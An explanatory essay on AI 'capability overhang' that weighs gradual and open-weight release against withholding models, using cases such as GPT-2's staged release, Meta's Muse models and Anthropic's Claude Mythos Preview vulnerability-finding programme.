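# Capability Overhang and the Shock of Sudden AI Releases

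## What a capability overhang is

A capability overhang is the gap between what the best existing AI systems can do and what the public and its institutions know they can do. AI companies use new models themselves before selling them, and some of those models never go on general sale. Legislators, hospitals and the people who defend computer networks therefore plan around systems weaker than the best that exist. The worry is that the gap closes in sudden jumps for which nobody has prepared. One suggested remedy is to let anyone download models somewhat weaker than the best, which would stay closed. Whether this would help depends on what the overhang consists of.

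One example involves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It holds that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased research version of its Claude model had raised the figure to 67.2%. It did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Two days later, Howlett wrote in *Scientific American*, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that Claude had made real progress on a related problem but had not solved the famous one.

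In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and came with millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the model was again an unreleased research version.

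Anyone who had formed a view of AI mathematics in August, even from Anthropic's own account, was badly out of date three months later and learned this only from an announcement. Anthropic may have trained a stronger model in between, or the August model may already have had abilities that Anthropic hadn't managed to elicit. People use the word "overhang" for both possibilities.

### Four meanings of the word

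The oldest meaning concerns computer chips. In October 2012, contributors to LessWrong, a web forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, were editing an entry on *Computing Overhang*. They used the term for when new algorithms suddenly exploit existing computing power far better than the old ones did. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the phrase "hardware overhang", and the forecasting group AI Impacts explained the mechanism in *Hardware overhang* (2018). If the world builds up a large stock of chips before anyone writes the software for powerful AI, there will already be enough chips to run many copies once the software exists, so many such systems will appear at once. This doesn't happen if the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive. A hardware overhang doesn't depend on secrecy and could exist even if every laboratory published everything.

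After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the word to the model itself. In a passage that Willison (2023) reposted, Clark wrote that GPT-4 "has a capability overhang" because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of what it could do, and everyone would find out together over the coming years. Developers train a language model on a great deal of text and then discover its abilities by trying it, rather than programming them in one at a time. Clark concluded that nobody knew the full range of misuses either. This kind of overhang is latent capability, meaning abilities that a released model already has but that nobody has yet found the right way to prompt.

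In another passage on Willison's site, Clark complains instead about capability that companies keep to themselves, saying the future is already here but "locked up in a datacenter, experimented with by small groups of people". That description has become more apt. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, so this is decent evidence that insiders see a large gap but poor evidence of its size.

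OpenAI defined the overhang differently in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026), as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. It tried to measure the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model produces while working through a problem. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber. Across more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, people in the leading countries used three times as many as people in the lagging ones. Even among active users of the version sold to businesses, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

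Reasoning tokens measure effort, which is only a rough proxy for capability, as OpenAI concedes. Rewriting a birthday message, for example, doesn't need ten minutes of machine reasoning. OpenAI also sells a remedy for the overhang, and much of the document advertises it: OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with governments. The company has also used more than one definition. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), dated 18 January, defined the overhang as the gap between what AI can do and the value people capture from it. Three days later, *How countries can end the capability overhang*, by Osborne (2026), the head of OpenAI for Countries, described a gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. Under this second definition, the gap would close if heavy users stopped using the tools, even though nobody would get more value from AI.

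OpenAI's comparisons are all between people who have access to released models. The argument about secrecy and shocks concerns capability that developers keep from the public. Latent capability is directly relevant to that argument, because a model that anyone can use may still have abilities that surprise everyone. The usage gap is much less relevant, because a person may know that ChatGPT can analyse a spreadsheet and not want to try it.

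### From the best internal model to what institutions believe

Four letters help to keep the argument straight. F, for frontier, is what the best internal model can do, where an internal model is one that its developer has trained and may be using but has not offered to the public. H is what the best hosted model can do, meaning a model that the public can use through a website or a programming interface while the developer keeps the trained parameters, or weights. P is what institutions believe the best AI can do. Then:

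overhang = F − P = (F − H) + (H − P)

The two parts add up to F − P because the H cancels. Splitting the total is useful because the parts have different causes. F − H is capability that developers hold back, and they can shrink it by releasing more of it. H − P is publicly available capability that institutions have overlooked, and it shrinks only when somebody notices. If a company releases a much stronger model and nobody pays attention, F − H falls, H − P rises by the same amount, and the overhang stays the same.

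The fourth letter, O, is what the best open-weight model can do, and it has lately trailed H. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, study its internals and retrain it, which includes training its safeguards away. The developer cannot take it back. Requests to a hosted model go to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter or refuse them, close the user's account or withdraw the model. Hosting also lets the developer set different terms for different customers, which an open-weight release does not. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model both as Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and as Mythos 5.2, which organisations have to apply for. The company explains on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that making models this strong generally available carries risks.

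The equation does not include O. Publishing a weaker model does not change F or H, so if open models reduce the overhang, they must do so by changing P.

P is hard to treat as a single quantity because each ministry, bank and newspaper has its own beliefs, and even specialists can lag. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In January 2026, the best model measured could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. Cotra's median forecast was that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecasts much too conservative. A forecast is not quite a belief about the present, but someone who misjudges how fast capabilities are growing will soon misjudge what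 current systems can do.

A shock is a sudden jump in P, even though F may have been climbing smoothly. P can also jump without a release, as it did with the Riemann proof. This happened again on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page document describing a model named Claude Mythos Preview but did not put the model on general sale. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company had found the model strikingly good at finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, and had assembled a consortium that included Amazon Web Services to harden code against such abilities. Anthropic staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so for six weeks F had been higher than anything the public knew about. The announcement raised P without changing what ordinary customers could buy.

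Outside inspectors can also change P, within limits. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got extensive access to the company to judge how much AI was speeding up AI research there. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore had to take much of the reasoning behind those conclusions on trust.

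Whether earlier release might have softened a shock, such as the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 or the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, depends on which part of the overhang caused the surprise. It might have helped if the surprise came from F − H. But if the surprise came from H − P, the capability was already available, and more releases might have gone unnoticed as well.

### Why months are not capability

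People usually state these gaps in months, saying for example that the best public model is four months behind the best internal one. How big a difference in capability that is depends on how fast the models are improving.

The usual way to make the conversion runs through METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a horizon of one hour gets through about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Suppose the horizon at the frontier doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it has grown from a starting length L to L × 2^(t/d). A model that trails by *g* months has the horizon that the frontier had *g* months ago, which is L × 2^((t−g)/d). Divide one by the other and the starting length drops out:

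frontier horizon ÷ trailing horizon = 2^(g/d)

| Doubling time *d* | 2 months behind | 4 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 4.4 months | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 6.5 times |
| 3.5 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 10.8 times |

In January 2026, OpenAI quoted a doubling time of seven months, which by then was arguably a historical average. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (4.4 months) in 2025. The bottom row shows what happens if the seven-month pace doubles. Cotra's two readings, which rose from five hours to 12 in two and a half months, would imply a doubling roughly every two months, but the second had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so that estimate is too uncertain to rely on.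 The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update covers only public models. A doubling time estimated from public models describes the growth of H, and using it to estimate F − H assumes that the hidden models improve at the same rate.

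In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that if progress speeds up, the same gap in time becomes a larger gap in capability. In the table, a company that always releases its models four months late goes from being 1.5 times ahead of the public to 2.2 times ahead. Even at a steady seven-month doubling, the lead grows when measured in hours of work. Four months is worth about 2.4 extra hours when the public model has a five-hour horizon, and nearly six when it has a 12-hour horizon.

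Uncertainty in the human completion times, some of which METR had to estimate, seems to have little effect on the conversion, because the formula needs only the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

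The bigger problem is what a "factor of two" means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so benchmarks can rank two models but cannot measure how much better one is. If Lewis is right, and the argument is hard to fault, nobody can calculate F − H, but we can still use the equation to work out where to look for an overhang.

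Tidy test tasks may also not resemble real work. In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google had reported from inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. Slower growth means a longer doubling time, so a four-month lead may matter less on real work than the table suggests. P can also be too high, because a government that planned around the extrapolated curve would believe AI systems were more capable than they are. Its overhang would then be negative.

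## The case for gradual public release

Supporters of gradual release believe institutions learn about AI mostly by encountering it. A ministry that sees ten modest improvements over three years can correct its expectations after each one. If all ten arrive together at the end of those three years, it has to correct its expectations in a hurry, with the strongest system already in use. OpenAI uses the term iterative deployment for the gradual approach, in which it releases a series of steadily stronger models so that developers and society learn from each one. Meta has at times gone further and argued for publishing the model weights too.

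### How small steps should help

OpenAI argued for gradual public release in its statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company expected such systems to speed up change throughout the world, and thought people would cope better if the change came in increments.

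Gradual release helps partly because people correct their expectations by using the models. OpenAI pointed out that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without real systems to look at. A release shrinks the overhang only if people try the new model and P goes up. In a 2024 talk at Stanford (Stanford eCorner, *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?*), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman described the alternative as building AGI "in a basement" while everyone else walks around blindfolded. He preferred to ship early, even though he considered ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best".

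Early release also exposes harms while they are small. OpenAI wanted to avoid situations in which the world has only one chance to get something right, and weak models leave room to correct mistakes. Laboratory testing can't fully replace release, because a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a model. For example, in a March 2024 comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. This is OpenAI's own account, but it illustrates the benefit of early release well, since both companies learned how real attackers use language models while the models were much weaker than today's.

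Rules and defences should also be better when people design them for systems that already exist. Altman guessed that some of his Stanford audience used ChatGPT to cheat on homework. A university would have struggled to write a sensible policy on that before students had a chatbot, because it would have had to guess what the chatbot got right and how students would use it. If gradual release works this way, the next model surprises people less because they have recent experience with one nearly as good.

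Small steps are better than one big one only if the damage from a jump grows faster than the size of the jump. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the jump. Ten units of progress arriving at once then do 100 units of damage, while ten single units do 10 in total. If the damage were proportional to the jump, both routes would do the same amount. The square is only an illustration, but something like it seems plausible. For example, a school can replace one kind of exam in a year, but would struggle to replace all of them in a week. The calculation also holds only if the school has recovered from each step before the next arrives, and this is the weak point of the argument.

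### Does experience with one model carry over to the next?

Experience with today's AI models is most useful if the next models resemble them. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous" world, developers learn little from weak systems, and they should practise for that moment by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says this was why it initially held back GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In that "continuous" world, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety.

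OpenAI added that people's views of the ChatGPT launch had depended on which of the two worlds they expected. Some saw it as a setback for safety, others as a chance to learn. OpenAI also conceded that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this concession should have been much bigger. Progress can be continuous overall and still include points at which a safety measure stops working. Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as releases that plausibly opened up something new, and expects the most important changes of this kind are still to come. The same increase in capability may let a model defeat a safeguard and do more damage once it has. Mowshowitz still supports iterative deployment for now, but only if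 developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

Under the Preparedness Framework described in its 2024 comment, OpenAI rated models from Low to Critical on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and promised not to deploy any whose risk remained above Medium after safeguards. It has also said from the beginning that it might abandon continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The 2025 statement listed some alternatives: testing a model in secure settings, giving it only to trusted users, or releasing what the AI produces rather than the AI itself.

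Anthropic has since given Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations and announced the Riemann proof without releasing the model that found it. Ordinary users could not try either model, so they missed the direct experience that iterative deployment was meant to provide.

Progress that seems smooth inside a company can look like a series of leaps to the public. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, Fridman asked whether more leaps like ChatGPT were coming, and Altman replied that it all felt "pretty continuous" to him. When Fridman said that there did seem to be leaps from outside, Altman explained that OpenAI had shown the world GPT-1, 2, 3 and 4, rather than working in secret until GPT-5, partly because "AI and surprise don't go together". If people still felt leaps, he said, OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" and should perhaps release even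 more iteratively, though he didn't know what that would involve.

This admission is significant because a stated purpose of the policy was to avoid what Altman called "shock updates". After four generations of public models, it had not worked even for someone who follows AI for a living. Smaller steps would not have helped much if people had overlooked what was already available.

### What downloadable weights would add

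The open-weight version of the argument starts from the fact that the public sees only the outputs of a hosted model. People who have the weights can do more, including three things relevant to the overhang.

Outsiders can study an open-weight model independently. In its 2024 comment, which supports both kinds of release, OpenAI says that open weights help academics research the internals of AI models. Outsiders can also retrain the model to see whether it can do more than it did at release. OpenAI recommends that developers test for this themselves before publishing weights. Independent study should therefore uncover latent capability and reduce H − P, provided that the open model is similar enough to the best hosted one for the findings to transfer.

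Organisations can also run the model on their own machines. OpenAI was writing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications. The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) observed that local use keeps data away from the developer, which matters in fields like healthcare and finance. This should also help with cyber defence. A hospital that can't send patient records or details of a break-in to an outside company could still use a local model to investigate the break-in. Hosted services can offer strict privacy terms, but these are of little use to an organisation that isn't allowed to share its data at all.

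The third addition is reach, because weights work without an internet connection, in countries where the developer sells nothing, and for researchers whose accounts a company would close. Hardware limits this reach in practice. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model that people can run at home, on two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Few homes have that equipment, so most people who use Muse Spark Open will probably do so through a company that hosts it. They can still choose among several hosts, none of which can withdraw the model for everybody.

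However, publishing the weights removes much of the feedback that makes iterative deployment work for the developer. The NTIA notes that the developer can no longer see or moderate what users do. OpenAI says it could not have disrupted the hacking groups if they had been running GPT-4 on their own hardware. Open weights let many more people learn about the model, but the developer learns less about misuse and can't act on what it does learn. For this reason, Mowshowitz distinguishes closed from open iterative deployment and thinks a company can responsibly move faster with the closed kind.

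President Biden ordered the NTIA's report on open weights in October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments. It concluded that the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never would be. Its press summary, NTIA (2024), recommended monitoring risks and leaving the weights of existing systems unrestricted. The agency wanted the government to measure, among other things, the lag between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and its appearing in open ones. It also warned that evidence of a danger might emerge only after someone had built or released a model that posed it. Gradual release partly addresses this problem, since the first model to show the danger should be fairly weak, but it doesn't help if that model is open and the danger is already serious.

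### Meta's changes of mind

Meta, the best-known company on the open side, began releasing its Llama models in February 2023. When it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could scrutinise them. He added that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check. This second argument only works if open models are nearly as capable as the best models available.

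A year later Zuckerberg was less sure. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he gave the risks of advanced AI as the reason for caution. In April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark as a closed model, according to TechCentral.ie. In August it changed course again, publishing Muse Glimmer, a small model trained to imitate Muse Spark, and promising to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta had commercial reasons, since its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness set it apart from them. Zuckerberg also wanted American open models to compete with Chinese ones, which people were going to download anyway.

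Meta kept the promise in October, but by then it had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept that one closed. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, contrasts this with what Zuckerberg said on the Sources podcast in September. He called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to hold back their most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

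The two positions are compatible. Zuckerberg complained about models that nobody outside the company can use, which is F − H. Wang explained why the best open model trails the best hosted one, which is H − O. A company could satisfy both men by putting every model on sale at once and publishing only the weaker ones. Meta's own conduct is less consistent, since according to Kitson it published no performance data for Muse Wonder, and people need some such data to judge what a new model can do.

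Zuckerberg's main worry is concentrated control rather than surprise. On the podcast, he said he was much more worried about a few laboratories or people controlling something so capable. That is a reason to spread the technology even if everybody knows exactly what it can do. It is also why his proposals include governance. Axios, in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026), reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. People who want open weights to prevent shocks and people who want them to prevent monopoly can agree about Muse Spark Open. They may disagree about a model that is open but well behind the frontier, since it could reassure the public about AI while leaving the few laboratories just as far ahead.

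### Would real gradualism mean waiting?

Scott Alexander raised the most damaging objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten shortly after OpenAI's 2023 statement. He argued that a company that really wanted society to adapt step by step would release one AI, wait until society had fully adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was about to release GPT-4. Nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of them. Alexander wrote that OpenAI was gradualist only in the sense that it wasn't doing all its research in secret and releasing everything at once.

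Alexander then considered how OpenAI might reply. One possible reply was that responsible companies had a lead over the others and could use it only once. Time for safety research is more valuable when dangerous systems are close, because researchers can study those systems directly, so the responsible companies should hurry now and slow down later. Another was that if researchers find the efficient algorithms early, further progress will need enormous new data centres, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If those algorithms remain undiscovered, a later AI might find them and improve very suddenly, which is the old worry about a hardware overhang. The third was that fast progress might cause an early, frightening accident that persuaded governments to act while there was still time.

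He doubted all three. Leads in AI had not lasted. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. The safety researchers he talked to were already fully occupied with existing models. Each plan also required companies to stop racing and become careful just when their products were most profitable.

These are good criticisms, but the first two replies defend fast research rather than fast release, and those are separate choices. A simple model shows why it matters. Suppose that the frontier advances by three units a month, that institutions can absorb two units a month of whatever they can see, and that F, H and P all start level. After a year:

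| Policy | F − H | H − P | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop in secret, release nothing | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Release every improvement at once | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Keep developing, but release only what institutions can absorb | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Slow development to the speed of absorption | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows what happens if companies follow Alexander's advice about releases but change nothing else. The public keeps up with every model on the market, but the companies get further ahead in private, and the overhang is as large as if they had released everything. Delaying releases removes the overhang only if companies also delay development, as Alexander wanted and as the last row shows.

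The best reply on OpenAI's behalf is that no single company controls how fast the frontier advances, and that at any given speed, releasing improvements as they come leaves a much smaller overhang than secrecy does. Alexander's own evidence supports this. If rivals catch up within months, a company that pauses its releases gives society only those months before somebody else sells something similar. But this reply gives up much of OpenAI's original promise that a gradual transition would give institutions time. In the second row, institutions still fall one unit further behind every month, and will keep doing so unless development slows or they learn faster. OpenAI partly acknowledged this in 2023, when it wrote that AI developers would probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments.

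The model leaves out that institutions may learn faster when they see more impressive capabilities, and that releases may attract money that speeds up frontier development. It also rates the second and third rows as equally good, although their risks differ. Immediate release lets anybody misuse the twelve units that society has not yet absorbed, while delayed release lets only the companies use them.

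The second row also requires companies to be willing to release what they build. According to Mills, by November 2026 employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI feared that their unreleased models were too unsafe to release. If they are right, gradual release can still prepare the public for the models that go on sale, but no longer for the most capable ones.

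## The case for holding models back until defences are ready

People who find a serious flaw in widely used software usually tell whoever can fix it, set a deadline, and publish afterwards. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The delay gives the software's maintainers time to write a patch, and the deadline stops them from ignoring the report. By convention, researchers publish 90 days after finding a flaw. If a patch comes out sooner, they wait about another 45 days so that users can install it. For flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines of 30 days for the most serious and 45 for the rest. A long delay protects users less if attackers with their own AI models can find the same flaw in the meantime.

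Holding back an AI model follows the same sequence as disclosing a software flaw. Defenders get the model first and repair what it could be used to break before everyone else gets it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned that this analogy has limits. Disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but the paper argued that AI researchers could not assume that disclosing their own work would too. The balance depends on whether other people would discover the same thing anyway and whether an adequate defence is possible. A maintainer can patch a web browser, for example, but no similar fix stops people from believing a fake news story.

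### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, developed the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Some AI safety researchers wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. Toner replied that this would fail because, although training the best model gets more expensive every year, matching any fixed level of capability quickly gets cheaper. For example, training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024). A permanent ban would have to cover more and more people with smaller and smaller computers, so it would become more intrusive and less effective.

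Toner proposed treating the delay between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available as an adaptation buffer, which defenders can use to prepare. Much of that work doesn't involve AI. Toner's examples include teaching power and water companies about the attacks they will soon face, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

A little algebra shows when this works. Suppose that defenders learn of a capability in month *k*, need *r* months to prepare, and face attackers who have it from month *s*. They are ready in time if

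k + r ≤ s

Secrecy makes *k* later, so a developer that holds a model back without telling anyone wastes part of the buffer. Good forecasts make *k* earlier. Toner thought that by 2025 the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. If nobody prepares defences, the delay achieves nothing.

Restricting access makes *s* later, but leaks can undo this delay. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to publish the weights afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. Toner adds that a new technique might suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. If AI advances so fast that several such threats arrive together,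 Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances". The argument also covers only people misusing AI, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that humans can't control.

A buffer can shrink the overhang without giving the public anything new to use, because institutions that believe the announcement raise their P, possibly above H. They then know that the best AI is better than anything they can buy.

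### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI tried something like this with GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it feared people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

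OpenAI and four outside research groups studied the models in the meantime. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The May model scored 6.07 out of 10, the August model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but in August it had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

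The nine months therefore produced knowledge but no reliable defence, and OpenAI released the full model anyway, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Time was also running out, since by August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. The delay lasted as long as it did partly because other people cooperated. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced a replication and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but decided not to after talking to the company and others.

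Many AI researchers complained at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that the gradual process was admirable but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the process as practice. He argued that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

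The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to having expected AI to arrive in a single leap. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, called this a rewriting of history. Brundage said that none of the caution rested on expecting a leap, and that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which was exactly what it now called iterative deployment. Brundage's larger worry was that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to wait.

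Brundage seems right about what OpenAI did, although the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared. The lack of misuse is poor evidence about whether the caution was necessary, because outsiders couldn't get the full model from OpenAI for most of those nine months. But the delay did little harm, and nobody in February 2019 had released a model like this before.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

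Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of the case for holding models back than GPT-2, because the danger was specific and defenders could act on it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as a general precaution, whereas releasing Mythos would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes how the company decided to withhold it. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that it spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely from 24 February, which it had not done with any earlier model. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model.

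On 7 April Anthropic announced a programme for defenders in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It let eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, use the model for defensive security work, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Much like Toner, it argued that similar capabilities would soon spread to people with worse intentions, so defenders should start at once.

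Some security specialists accepted this, including the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. That is good evidence that Mythos was ahead at carrying out attacks, though finding flaws is a somewhat different skill. In June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

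Anthropic wrote in a progress report on 22 May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The new model also helped staff at a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

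Open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's public count on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it on 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
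| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. Some of the remaining reports are false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check. Others describe flaws that maintainers have already patched quietly, without Anthropic noticing.

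Outside checks give further reasons for caution. Around the end of August, Garrity compared Anthropic's figures with the company's detailed ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic's headline count was 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called 51.3% serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own data.

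Anthropic acknowledges that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. People still have to confirm each flaw, write the patch and get users to install it. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. A longer buffer before release would therefore help these projects only if somebody also paid for more people to do the repairs, because otherwise the backlog of unfixed flaws would grow.

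### What was ready when Fable went on sale?

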